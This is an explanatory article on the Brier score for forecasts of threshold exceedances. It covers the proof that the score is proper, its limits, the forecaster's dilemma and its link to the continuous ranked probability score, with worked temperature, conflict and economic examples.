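# The Brier score for threshold-exceedance forecasts and its use alongside continuous scores

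## Forecasting an amount and forecasting whether it crosses a threshold

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts of the probability that an event will happen. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right every time to 1 for one who was certain and wrong every time.

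Many events that people care about occur when an amount passes a stated value, such as when the temperature rises above 35 °C, fighting kills at least 25 people in a year, or a hospital has more patients than beds. These events are called threshold exceedances. A forecast of the amount that includes its uncertainty also implies a probability of exceedance. The Brier score measures the accuracy of that probability, while other scores measure the accuracy of the forecast of the amount itself. A forecast can do well on one type of score and badly on the other.

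### From a predicted distribution to an exceedance probability

A forecaster predicting tomorrow's maximum temperature in a city can give a point forecast, which is a single number such as 33 °C. A predicted distribution carries more information because it spreads probability over all the temperatures that might occur. For example, a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 33 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C puts about two thirds of the probability between 31 and 35 °C, and hardly any below 27 °C or above 39 °C.

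The cumulative distribution function, F, is another way to write down the same forecast. For any value x, F(x) is the probability that the temperature turns out to be x or lower. In the example F climbs from almost 0 at very low temperatures to almost 1 at very high ones, and it passes 0.5 at the mean. At 35 °C, one standard deviation above the mean, it has reached 0.841. The rest is the exceedance probability, the probability that the forecast gives to a temperature above the threshold:

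1 − F(35) = 1 − 0.841 = 0.159

A user can therefore read both an amount and the chance of crossing a threshold from one forecast. The forecast temperature is about 33 °C, give or take 2 °C, and the chance that it will pass 35 °C is roughly one in six. The same subtraction works at any other threshold, giving a probability of 0.933 for 30 °C, 0.023 for 37 °C and about 1 in 4,300 for 40 °C.

A statistician can also train a model to predict this probability directly, using only a record of whether each past day exceeded the threshold. *Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) compares this method with deriving the probability from a predicted distribution, for wind and rain. The direct method discards the size of each observation, so the model learns the same thing from a day that fell a tenth of a degree short of the threshold as from one that fell fifteen degrees short.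 It also limits the model to the chosen threshold, whereas a single predicted distribution gives a probability for every threshold.

Forecasters can answer both questions from tomorrow's observed maximum temperature, which might be 35.4 °C. For the threshold question, they convert the observation to an event indicator, which is 1 if the temperature passed the threshold and 0 if it did not. Maximums of 35.4 °C and 41 °C both become 1 because both passed the threshold.

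Conventions differ on whether an amount equal to the threshold counts as an exceedance. Baggio and Muzy count it. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, count only amounts strictly above the threshold, which suits records because a tie does not break one. The choice makes no difference for a continuous distribution such as the normal, because the probability of exactly 35 °C is zero. It does matter for whole numbers, since "at least 25 deaths" includes 25 and "more than 25 deaths" does not.

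### Counting members of an ensemble

Weather services often have no formula for the predicted distribution and instead approximate it with an ensemble, a set of simulated outcomes. According to the *Forecaster User Guide* of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), each simulation, or member, in the centre's ensemble starts from slightly altered data about the current state of the atmosphere, and the members diverge to give a range of possible outcomes.

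The exceedance probability is then the share of ensemble members in which the event occurs. ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* gives an example for rain. If 34% of the members have at least 2 mm in twelve hours, the probability of that event is 34%. In the temperature example, 8 of 50 members might be above 35 °C, which gives an exceedance probability of 8/50, or 0.16. This is the closest a 50-member ensemble can get to 0.159, because the share can change only in steps of 0.02.

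Counting members gives a noisy estimate of the probability. If the 50 members were random draws from the normal distribution above, the share above 35 °C would vary between ensembles with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a count of 6 or 10 would not be unusual. The problem is worse far out in the tail. The distribution gives a probability of 0.023 of exceeding 37 °C, but nearly a third of such ensembles would have no member above that threshold, and a plain count would then give a probability of zero. ECMWF warns users against reading zero members as 0% and mentions 1–2% as a more sensible figure, depending on the ensemble size and the statistical assumptions.

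### Why users ask about thresholds

A threshold often marks the point at which someone has to act, and ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* gives this as the reason for letting users choose their own. It also warns that a forecaster who looks only at the ensemble average can miss a severe storm. Every member may contain the storm, each in a slightly different place, while the average of the members shows only a shallow depression with weak winds.

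Heat warnings use official thresholds. Meteorologists in China class a day as high-temperature weather when its maximum is at least 35 °C, and the national alerts use 37 and 40 °C, according to *Reflections on the Evolution of Heat Alert Systems* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). In the United States, the rules also set thresholds for probability. Under the National Weather Service's *WFO Non-Precipitation Weather Products Specification* (2025), local offices should issue a watch for a hazard such as extreme heat when the chance of meeting the local criteria is at least 50%, and a warning or advisory when it is at least 80%. Forecasters may use their judgment, but if an office follows the guideline and forecasts a 60% chance when the true chance is 40%, it will issue a watch even though the true chance is too low for one.

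Some threshold questions span several days. In Britain, a heatwave requires at least three consecutive days on which the maximum temperature reaches the county's threshold, according to the Met Office's *Heat alerts explained as Europe faces extreme temperatures*. The three daily probabilities are not enough to forecast this, because hot days tend to cluster and multiplying the probabilities would treat the days as independent. With an ensemble, the forecaster can count the members in which all three days reach the threshold.

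In conflict research, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records a dispute between a government and another party as an armed conflict once the fighting causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, and as a war once it causes at least 1,000. A forecast of only the number of deaths can be badly misleading. For a country at peace, the best single guess for next month is usually zero, but Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2025), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, point out that this guess can hide a serious chance of more than 1,000 deaths. They add that forecasting the probability of passing a threshold only partly solves this, because the probability may be wrong and does not describe the rest of the range. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) argues for forecasting the whole distribution because a policymaker who expects 10 deaths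 on average can act earlier on learning that there is a small chance of 1,000.

### What scores measure

A score is a number computed from a forecast and the observation that followed, then averaged over many cases. Probability forecasts need this averaging because only a long run of them can show whether the probabilities were good. If tomorrow's maximum is 36 °C, that does not make the exceedance probability of 0.159 wrong, since events with about a one-in-six chance happen regularly.

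A continuous score evaluates a forecast of the amount itself. The simplest one for a point forecast is the absolute error. If the forecast is 33 °C and the observation is 35.4 °C, the error is 2.4 °C. For a predicted distribution, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the gap between the forecast and observed cumulative distributions over all values and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. A distribution scores well on the CRPS if it is narrow and close to the observed value. The Brier score at 35 °C uses only the forecast probability of exceeding that threshold, 0.159, and whether the temperature exceeded it.

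Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution or probability. This protects against gaming, but a good score does not show which strengths of the forecast produced it, so forecasters also look at separate qualities.

Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match the frequencies with which the events occur. For example, if the forecasts are calibrated, the temperature will pass 35 °C on about 16 in every 100 days for which the forecast probability of passing it was about 0.16. It will also pass 35 °C on about 5 in every 100 days given a probability of 0.05, and about 70 in every 100 given 0.70.

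Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event occurs than to cases where it does not. It depends only on how the probabilities are ranked, so halving every probability in a well-calibrated set of forecasts makes them too low without changing their discrimination.

A forecast can also be well calibrated but have no discrimination. If the city exceeds 35 °C on 18 days out of 365, the base rate (the share of cases in which the event occurs) is about 0.05. Someone who forecasts a probability of 0.05 every morning, in January and July alike, is well calibrated over the year but has no discrimination.

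### Two meanings of overprediction

"Overprediction" can mean predicting amounts that are too large or assigning an event a probability higher than its observed frequency. A forecaster can make either error without making the other.

Suppose that over many days the actual temperature follows the distribution in the running example, with a mean of 33 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Every day, Anna forecasts a normal distribution with a mean of 34 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and Ben forecasts one with a mean of 33 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C.

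| | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability above 33 °C | Probability above 35 °C | Probability above 37 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual temperatures | 33 °C | 2 °C | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| Anna's forecast | 34 °C | 1 °C | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.001 |
| Ben's forecast | 33 °C | 4 °C | 0.500 | 0.309 | 0.159 |

Anna's forecast temperatures are one degree too high on average, but her probability of exceeding 35 °C is exactly right because her distribution is also too narrow, which exactly offsets the shift. Ben gets the average temperature right but overpredicts how often the temperature exceeds 35 °C. Over 100 days, his probabilities add up to about 31 exceedances, but about 16 occur.

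The occurrence ratio, Q, quantifies Ben's fault. Q is the sum of the forecast exceedance probabilities divided by the number of observed exceedances, so a value above 1 means overprediction in total. Ben's Q is about 1.9 at 35 °C and about 7 at 37 °C. Anna's is 1 at 35 °C, but the same forecast overpredicts exceedances at 33 °C and heavily underpredicts them at 37 °C, so a claim that someone overpredicts exceedances has to name the threshold.

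A Q of 1 does not establish that forecasts are calibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 on 100 days and 0.3 on another 100, and the threshold is passed on 20 days in each group. The probabilities and the exceedances both total 40, so Q is exactly 1, although the probabilities were half the observed frequency in the first group and one and a half times it in the second. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of weather forecasts far into the tail, gives the same caution about ratios near 1.

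A correct exceedance probability does not determine how far the amount will exceed the threshold. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) separates the occurrence of an extreme event from its severity once it has occurred. Anna's forecast gives the correct probability of exceeding 35 °C but underestimates the severity. On days above the threshold, the average excess under her distribution is about half a degree, while the actual average is about one degree.

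### How a better forecast can have worse threshold probabilities

The exceedance probability is computed from the predicted distribution, so a perfect distribution would give the right probability. Real corrections are imperfect, and one that improves a continuous score may not improve the exceedance probability, because the score averages the correction's effects over the whole range of temperatures, most of which is far from a high threshold. In *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025), an ECMWF technical memorandum, Ruparell and colleagues call this both the strength and the weakness of the CRPS, which summarises average performance well but does not show performance at any particular threshold.

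Small shifts in probability matter especially at high thresholds, because so little probability lies above them. In the running example, moving 0.02 of probability from 36 °C to 38 °C raises the mean by only 0.04 °C, but it raises the probability of passing 37 °C from 0.023 to 0.043 and nearly doubles the expected number of such days. A correction that removes a large error from ordinary days can easily introduce a small shift like this and still improve the average score. According to Wang and colleagues, the danger is that people choose a forecast for its score over the full distribution and then read the probabilities of rare events from it.

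## The Brier score and why it rewards the true probability

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Weather services already graded their forecasters by formula, and Brier complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a formula that gave them no reason to report anything but their real opinion, and he thought this was possible if they forecast probabilities.

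### Brier's formula and the modern one

Brier allowed for any number of categories, such as rain, snow and dry weather. On each occasion the forecaster gives every category a probability, and these add up to 1. The score is

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

where n is the number of occasions, fᵢⱼ is the forecast probability of category j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that category occurred and 0 if it did not. With only two categories, every error enters the sum twice. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 also gives dry weather 0.3, so if it rains both numbers are off by 0.3. Brier's score therefore runs from 0 to 2.

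For yes-or-no events, forecasters now usually count only the event itself, which halves the value:

BS = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

For a threshold u, pᵢ is the exceedance probability, 1 − Fᵢ(u), and oᵢ is the event indicator, 1 or 0.

In the running example, the forecast probability of passing 35 °C is 0.1587. If the temperature does not pass 35 °C, the forecast scores 0.1587² = 0.025. If it does, the forecast scores (1 − 0.1587)² = 0.708.

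Brier illustrated his formula with ten actual forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who knew only that frequency would have done best to give rain a probability of 0.3 every time, for a modern score of 0.21. A constant forecast of 0.2 would have scored 0.22.

The Weather Bureau had already tried the score for several months on experimental six-hour precipitation forecasts. Some forecasters objected at first, which Brier attributed mostly to misunderstanding or to disillusionment at finding how rarely anyone could predict precipitation with much confidence.

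### The proof

Let π be the true probability of the event and p the probability that the forecaster reports. The event occurs with probability π, and the forecaster then scores (1 − p)². It fails to occur with probability 1 − π, and the score is then p². The expected score weights each result by its probability:

E = π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p²

Multiplying out the brackets gives

E = π − 2πp + πp² + p² − πp² = p² − 2πp + π

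Adding and subtracting π² turns this into

E = (p − π)² + π(1 − π)

The forecaster controls only the first term, the squared difference between the reported probability p and the true probability π. This term is zero when p = π and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability gives a lower expected score than any other report. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper for the probability of the event.

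The second term, π(1 − π), is the variance of the outcome. It measures how unpredictable the event is to someone who already knows its probability. It is largest, at 0.25, when π is 0.5, and it is zero when the event is certain or impossible.

Anna's and Ben's forecasts from the earlier example illustrate both terms. The true probability of passing 35 °C is 0.159, so the second term is 0.1335 for any forecaster. Anna reports the true probability, so her expected score is 0.1335. Ben reports 0.309, which adds 0.15² = 0.0225 and brings his expected score to 0.1560. Brier's constant forecasts fit the same formula. If it rains three times in ten, reporting 0.2 instead of 0.3 raises the expected score by 0.1² = 0.01, from 0.21 to 0.22.

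π can also stand for what the forecaster believes, and the algebra does not change. On that reading, the proof shows that honesty is the best policy for a forecaster who wants a low score, even one whose beliefs are wrong. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prefer this reading and consider the phrase "true probability" misleading, because different forecasters can believe different things about the same event. If π is instead the frequency with which the event occurs in cases of that kind, the proof shows that the more accurate of two forecasters will score better in the long run. Evaluators rely on this second reading when they compare forecasting systems.

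Mathematicians soon extended the idea beyond Brier's score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), in 1956 McCarthy characterised all proper scores for a finite set of outcomes, and in 1971 Savage used them as a foundation for subjective probability theory. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gave the definition forecasters now use, which covers whole predicted distributions as well as single probabilities.

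The formula also shows why estimating a probability from a small ensemble worsens the score. Random variation in the number of members above the threshold widens the gap between the forecast probability and π, adding p(1 − p)/M to the score on average, where M is the number of members and p is the probability that an unlimited number of them would give. At 35 °C this comes to about 0.003 for 50 members and 0.013 for 10, so a larger ensemble can score better because of its size alone. *Beyond the record*, which compares ensembles of 32 to 64 members, uses a "fair" Brier score that subtracts an estimate of this noise from each squared error.

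### Why the error is squared

Taking the plain distance between probability and outcome, |p − o|, might seem simpler. Its expected value is

π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p = π + (1 − 2π)p

This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end. The forecaster does best by reporting 0 if π is below 0.5 and 1 if π is above 0.5. The table compares the two scores for an event with a true probability of 0.3.

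| Reported probability | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A forecaster who believes the event has a probability of 0.3 and reports it has an expected absolute error of 0.42, but could reduce this to 0.30 by forecasting 0 instead. Under the Brier score, the same change raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30, which is worse. Brier had this temptation in mind when he wrote that a forecaster who forecasts only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

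A heat forecaster graded on absolute error would get the best expected score by reporting 0 whenever the chance of exceeding 35 °C was below one half. Users would then be unable to tell a 2% chance from a 40% chance.

Scoring forecasters by profit can also distort the probabilities they report. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on prediction-market questions, grades them with the Brier score because an agent can raise its trading profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, whether or not its probabilities are accurate.

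### What the guarantee does not cover

The proof concerns only the probability of exceeding one threshold. As a score of the whole predicted distribution, the Brier score is still proper, because the true distribution gives the true exceedance probability, and no other probability has a better expected score. It is not strictly proper, because other distributions can tie with the true one. Anna's forecast is a degree too warm and much too narrow, but at 35 °C it gets the same score as the actual distribution every day. A normal distribution with a mean of 25 °C and a standard deviation of 10 °C would too, because it also puts 0.159 of its probability above 35 °C, although it is useless as a temperature forecast.

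The proof also assumes that the recorded outcome is correct. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that wrong or ambiguous records stop scores from being strictly proper. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.02 and a random 5% of the records are wrong. The records will then show the event in 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8% of cases, and the forecaster will get the best expected score by reporting 0.068. The score is still proper for the recorded event, but when the real event is rare, the two probabilities may be quite different.

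### Overprediction and underprediction cost the same

The penalty (p − π)² depends on the size of the error, not its direction. If an event has a true probability of 0.1, reports of 0.05 and 0.15 both have an expected score of 0.0925.

Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, demonstrated this with simulated forecasts for 1,000 cases at a time, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One set of forecasts was always 0.1 too high, and another was randomly 0.1 too high or too low. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.166 for forecasts equal to the true probabilities, although only the first set overpredicted overall. Overprediction therefore worsens the Brier score, but the score does not show the direction of the errors. To find that, an evaluator needs the occurrence ratio or a decomposition of the score.

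Equal treatment can also conflict with what users want. Hoessly gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.1 and two models, one that forecasts 0 and one that forecasts 0.25. The forecast of 0 has the better expected score, 0.1000 against 0.1125, because it is closer to 0.1. Someone who has to prepare for the event might well prefer the forecast of 0.25, because it warns that the event could happen.

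The logarithmic score penalizes overprediction and underprediction differently. It is −log p if the event occurs and −log(1 − p) if it does not, and it too is strictly proper. With natural logarithms, the forecast in the running example scores 1.84 if the temperature passes 35 °C and 0.17 if it does not. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) notes that the score's expected value splits much as the Brier score's does, into the uncertainty of the outcome and a penalty for the gap between the report and the truth. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that when two reports miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the one nearer to 0.5 receives the smaller penalty. When the true probability is 0.1, a report of 0.05 adds 0.021 to the expected logarithmic score and a report of 0.15 adds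 only 0.011. The score therefore penalizes underprediction more for rare events and overprediction more for events that are more likely than not. A report of 0 gets an infinite penalty if the event then happens, which reverses the ranking of Hoessly's two models. This penalty is useful where nobody should rule out a disaster, but it is awkward with ensembles, where a plain count of members often gives a probability of zero and a single event after such a forecast makes the average infinite. The Brier score never exceeds 1 for any case, so no single forecast can dominate a long record.

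### How to read the size of a Brier score

Even a forecaster who knows every true probability π has an expected Brier score equal to the average of π(1 − π), which is zero only if every outcome is certain in advance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is one sixth. A score of exactly 0 requires every forecast to be either 0 or 1 and correct, and Hoessly suggests treating it as a sign of a mistake or of overfitting.

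A low score may mean only that the event is rare. Hoessly simulated forecasts of osteoporosis and smoking based on a US health survey in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Forecasts that gave each person's true probability of smoking had a median score of 0.168. Forecasts of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high for everyone scored 0.064, which looks far better, even though they put the average risk at more than double its true value.

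The same thing happens when the threshold changes. Ben gives a probability of 0.159 of passing 37 °C, about seven times the true figure, and his expected score there is 0.041. A forecaster who gives the true probability at 35 °C has an expected score of 0.133. This comparison doesn't show who is better, because 37 °C is an easier threshold to score well on. A forecaster who gave the true probability at 37 °C would expect 0.022, about half of Ben's score.

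Differences in how hard the events are to predict easily outweigh differences in forecast quality. If the true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, a perfect forecaster's expected score rises by 0.07, while misjudging either probability by 0.1 adds only 0.01. Hoessly therefore advises comparing Brier scores on the same cases and treating comparisons between datasets with great caution, even when the event is equally common in both.

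Evaluators often express the result relative to a reference forecast, as the Brier skill score:

BSS = 1 − BS/BS_ref

A skill score of 0 means no improvement on the reference, and 1 means a perfect score. The usual reference forecast is always the base rate b, which has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). If the evaluator calculates b from the same outcomes used to score the forecasts, the skill score is no longer exactly proper, although Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the problem fades in large samples.

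Jolliffe and Stephenson also proved that no proper score averaged over separate cases can be equitable. An equitable score gives every constant forecast the same expected score, on the grounds that all constant forecasts are equally unskilled, and so provides a natural zero for skill. Under the Brier score, a constant forecast c has an expected score of (c − b)² + b(1 − b), which changes with c. Any proper score must make the best forecast depend on the probability of the event, so it cannot give all constant forecasts the same expected score. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more important than equitability.

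A forecast that fails to beat the base rate can still be useful. If the true probabilities all lie close together, even forecasts that match them exactly can improve on the base rate only slightly, and in a small sample chance can hide the improvement. In one of Hoessly's simulations, with true probabilities between 0 and 0.2 and 300 cases per sample, forecasts that matched the true probabilities scored worse than the sample's own base rate in 6% of the samples.

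### The forecaster's dilemma

The proof weights both outcomes by how often they happen, so it holds only if the evaluator scores every case. Suppose an evaluator who cares about heat keeps only the days that passed 35 °C. The outcome is then always 1, and the score on each of those days is

(1 − p)²

When the evaluator keeps only the days that exceeded the threshold, the score no longer depends on the true probability, and the best report is always 1. A forecaster who reports 1 every day gets a perfect score of 0, while an honest forecaster who reports 0.159 gets 0.708. False alarms don't affect the score because the evaluator excluded the days on which they occurred. Keeping only the days that stayed below the threshold would instead make 0 the best report.

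People do this without meaning to whenever they ask, after a disaster, who saw it coming. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2007–08 financial crisis, after which the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it. It also cites the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison over the lack of a warning, and the Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a more everyday version, in which a shop runs out of strawberries by midday and the staff ask whether the forecast had predicted such demand.

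A good forecast nearly always looks bad in such a review. In the running example, the distribution with a mean of 33 °C is exactly right. On the days that pass 35 °C, the temperature averages about 36 °C, so a reviewer who looks only at those days will conclude that the forecast was about three degrees too low. The forecaster faces a dilemma because this kind of review favors exaggerated forecasts over honest ones.

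Lerch and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 10,000 cases. Each observation was the sum of a predictable part and random noise, which contributed two thirds of the variance. They compared three forecasts. The perfect forecast used the predictable part and the correct size of the noise. The unconditional forecast was the long-run distribution, the same for every case. The extremist forecast was the perfect forecast shifted upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the observations. The table gives their CRPS results, where lower is better. The last column uses a threshold-weighted CRPS, which includes every case but counts only errors in the part of the distribution above the threshold.

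| Forecast | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only the highest 5% of observations | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

When all cases are scored, the extremist forecast ranks worst by a wide margin. It gives an average probability of about 0.8 to an event that happens 5% of the time, an occurrence ratio of about 16. When only the highest 5% of observations are scored, it ranks best. The threshold-weighted score ranks it last again, but gives the other two nearly equal scores.

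The reversal depends on how predictable the observations are. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small, the perfect forecast scored best even on the extreme cases, because it was already close to the observed value and a large upward shift overshot it. They concluded that the dilemma arises in systems that are hard to predict, such as economies and earthquakes. For probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event, the problem remains however predictable the event is, because a forecast of 1 always gets the best possible score when only the cases where the event occurred are scored.

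Their explanation covers any proper score. Evaluating forecasts only on certain outcomes ranks them the same way as multiplying the score by a weight that depends on the outcome, here 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Citing a result by Gneiting and Ranjan, they show that the forecaster then does best by multiplying the true distribution by the same weight and rescaling it to add up to 1. In the running example, this means cutting off the distribution below 35 °C, which gives a forecast with an average of about 36 °C every day. That forecast has an exceedance probability of 1, as in the binary case.

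Lerch and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Of four statistical models, one that let its parameters and volatility change over time had the best CRPS for growth one quarter ahead, 0.292 against 0.330 for a simpler model with constant volatility. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model was slightly ahead, 0.654 against 0.659. Such a small gap over about eleven quarters would be weak evidence by itself, but the inflation results are stronger. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to predict the current quarter worse than a year ahead, which makes little sense as a finding about the models. With the threshold-weighted score over all quarters, the more flexible model was again mostly the best, and forecasts for the current quarter were mostly better than those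 for a year ahead.

The recent paper *Beyond the record* evaluates two-day-ahead forecasts of heat far beyond the previous local record. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted such heat 8.31 times as often as it occurred. On the 28 cases where it did occur, the CRPS of WeatherNext 2, an AI system, was 17.9% worse than the ECMWF ensemble's, but over all cases WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 52.8% better.

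Scoring only the cases where the event occurred can make a forecast that is too high look better than it is, though it does not always reverse a ranking. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that two AI systems forecast record heat better than the raw ECMWF ensemble, whether they scored all cases or only the records. They also tested a statistically corrected version of the ensemble, which predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred. This version matched the AI systems on errors for the records alone but was clearly worse on the Brier score over all cases.

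An evaluator can still concentrate on extremes without creating the dilemma. Wessel and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance from the 1979–2017 climate and scored every case against them, including the days when nothing unusual happened. Selecting cases by the forecast is also safe, according to Lerch and colleagues. For example, an evaluator can check how often the temperature passed 35 °C on all the days when the forecaster gave that at least a 50% chance, because those days include the false alarms.

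## How the continuous ranked probability score combines Brier scores at every threshold

The Brier score at 35 °C evaluates a predicted temperature distribution only at that threshold. An evaluator can score the same forecast at 34 °C, 36 °C or any other temperature, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the CRPS to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler and call it the most popular score in meteorology for forecasts of amounts.

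### Adding up the thresholds

For a predicted cumulative distribution F and an observed amount y, the score is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The integral runs over all values z. The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observation y is z or lower and 0 otherwise, so as a function of z it is the cumulative distribution of a forecast that assigns probability 1 to the observed value.

The formula uses the probability of staying at or below z, while the Brier score for an exceedance uses the probability of passing z. Squaring removes the difference. With p = 1 − F(z) as the exceedance probability and o = 1 − 1{y ≤ z} as the event indicator,

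(p − o)² = (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})²

The expression inside the integral is therefore the Brier score for exceeding z on that one occasion. Suppose the forecast is the normal distribution from the running example, with mean 33 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the observed temperature is 34 °C.

| Threshold | Forecast probability of exceeding it | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 °C | 0.841 | 1 | 0.025 |
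| 33 °C | 0.500 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 35 °C | 0.159 | 0 | 0.025 |

The Brier score peaks at 0.48 just below 34 °C, where the forecast gave a probability of 0.31 to an event that occurred. Just above 34 °C it drops to 0.10, because the event no longer occurs and the same low probability is closer to the outcome. Far from the observation in either direction, the forecast was almost certain and correct, so those thresholds add almost nothing to the total area under the curve, which is 0.66 °C.

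ECMWF's guide for hydrologists describes the CRPS as what an evaluator gets by adding thresholds until there is one at every value. A coarse version already comes close. Scoring this forecast at 30.5 °C, 31.5 °C and so on, one degree apart, and adding the results gives 0.65. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give the exact answer:

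CRPS = σ [d(2Φ(d) − 1) + 2φ(d) − 1/√π], where d = (y − μ)/σ

Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density. Here d is 0.5, so the expression in brackets equals 0.331, and doubling it gives 0.66 °C.

For counts such as deaths or cases, F stays flat between whole numbers and the integral becomes a sum:

CRPS = Σₖ (F(k) − 1{y ≤ k})², for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose a forecast gives probabilities of 0.7 to no deaths, 0.2 to one death and 0.1 to two, and one person dies. The forecast probability of at least one death is 0.3, and this happened, so the Brier score is 0.49. The forecast probability of at least two deaths is 0.1, and this did not happen, so the Brier score is 0.01. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the sum of these Brier scores over thresholds one death apart, which is 0.50 deaths.

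Scoring cumulative probabilities gives credit for near misses. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software library, gives an example with three ordered categories in which the third occurs. One forecaster is certain of the first category and another is certain of the second. Brier's original score for several categories gives both the same score. The ranked probability score, which applies the Brier score to cumulative probabilities, gives the first forecaster 2 and the second 1.

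### The CRPS as a distance

If the predicted distribution has a finite mean, the CRPS also equals

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the observation, and the second is half the average distance between two draws, which measures the forecast's spread. In the running example these are 1.79 °C and 1.13 °C, and the difference is again 0.66 °C.

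A point forecast has no spread, so the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. A point forecast of 33 °C would score 1 °C if the temperature reached 34 °C. Gneiting and Raftery value this property because it lets an evaluator compare single numbers with distributions on one scale.

With an ensemble, the averages run over its members. If five members forecast 31, 32, 33, 36 and 37 °C and the observation is 34 °C, the members lie 2.2 °C from the observation on average. Half the average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance from itself, is 1.28 °C. Subtracting this spread term gives a CRPS of 0.92 °C. Like the Brier score, this value includes a penalty for the small size of the ensemble. A "fair" version leaves out the zero distances, which raises the spread term to 1.6 °C and lowers the score to 0.60 °C.

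### Why the CRPS is proper

The formula subtracts the spread, so a forecaster might hope to score better by exaggerating it. ECMWF's guide raises this concern and answers it by referring to the integral form.

Let G be the true distribution. The proof for the Brier score split its expected value into the squared error of the probability and the variance of the outcome. At a threshold z, this gives

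(F(z) − G(z))² + G(z)(1 − G(z))

Integrating over all thresholds gives the expected CRPS:

E = ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz + ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz

The forecaster controls only the first integral, which is zero when F = G. Reporting the true distribution gives the best expected Brier score at every threshold, so no other report can have a better expected total.

The CRPS is also strictly proper, unlike a Brier score at one threshold. Cumulative distributions are continuous from the right, so if F and G differ at some value, they also differ over an interval just above it, and the first integral is greater than zero. Anna's forecast has the same expected Brier score as the true distribution at 35 °C, but her errors at other thresholds raise her expected CRPS to 1.40 °C, compared with 1.13 °C for the true distribution.

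Exaggerating the spread doesn't help either. With the mean correctly at 33 °C, the expected CRPS depends on the reported standard deviation as follows.

| Reported standard deviation | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| 0 °C (a point forecast) | 1.60 °C |
| 1 °C | 1.22 °C |
| 2 °C (true) | 1.13 °C |
| 4 °C (Ben) | 1.31 °C |
| 8 °C | 2.07 °C |

Strict propriety requires distributions with a finite mean. If the true distribution has tails so heavy that its mean is infinite or undefined, the second integral is infinite, and so is every forecast's expected score. An honest forecast then has the same expected score as any other.

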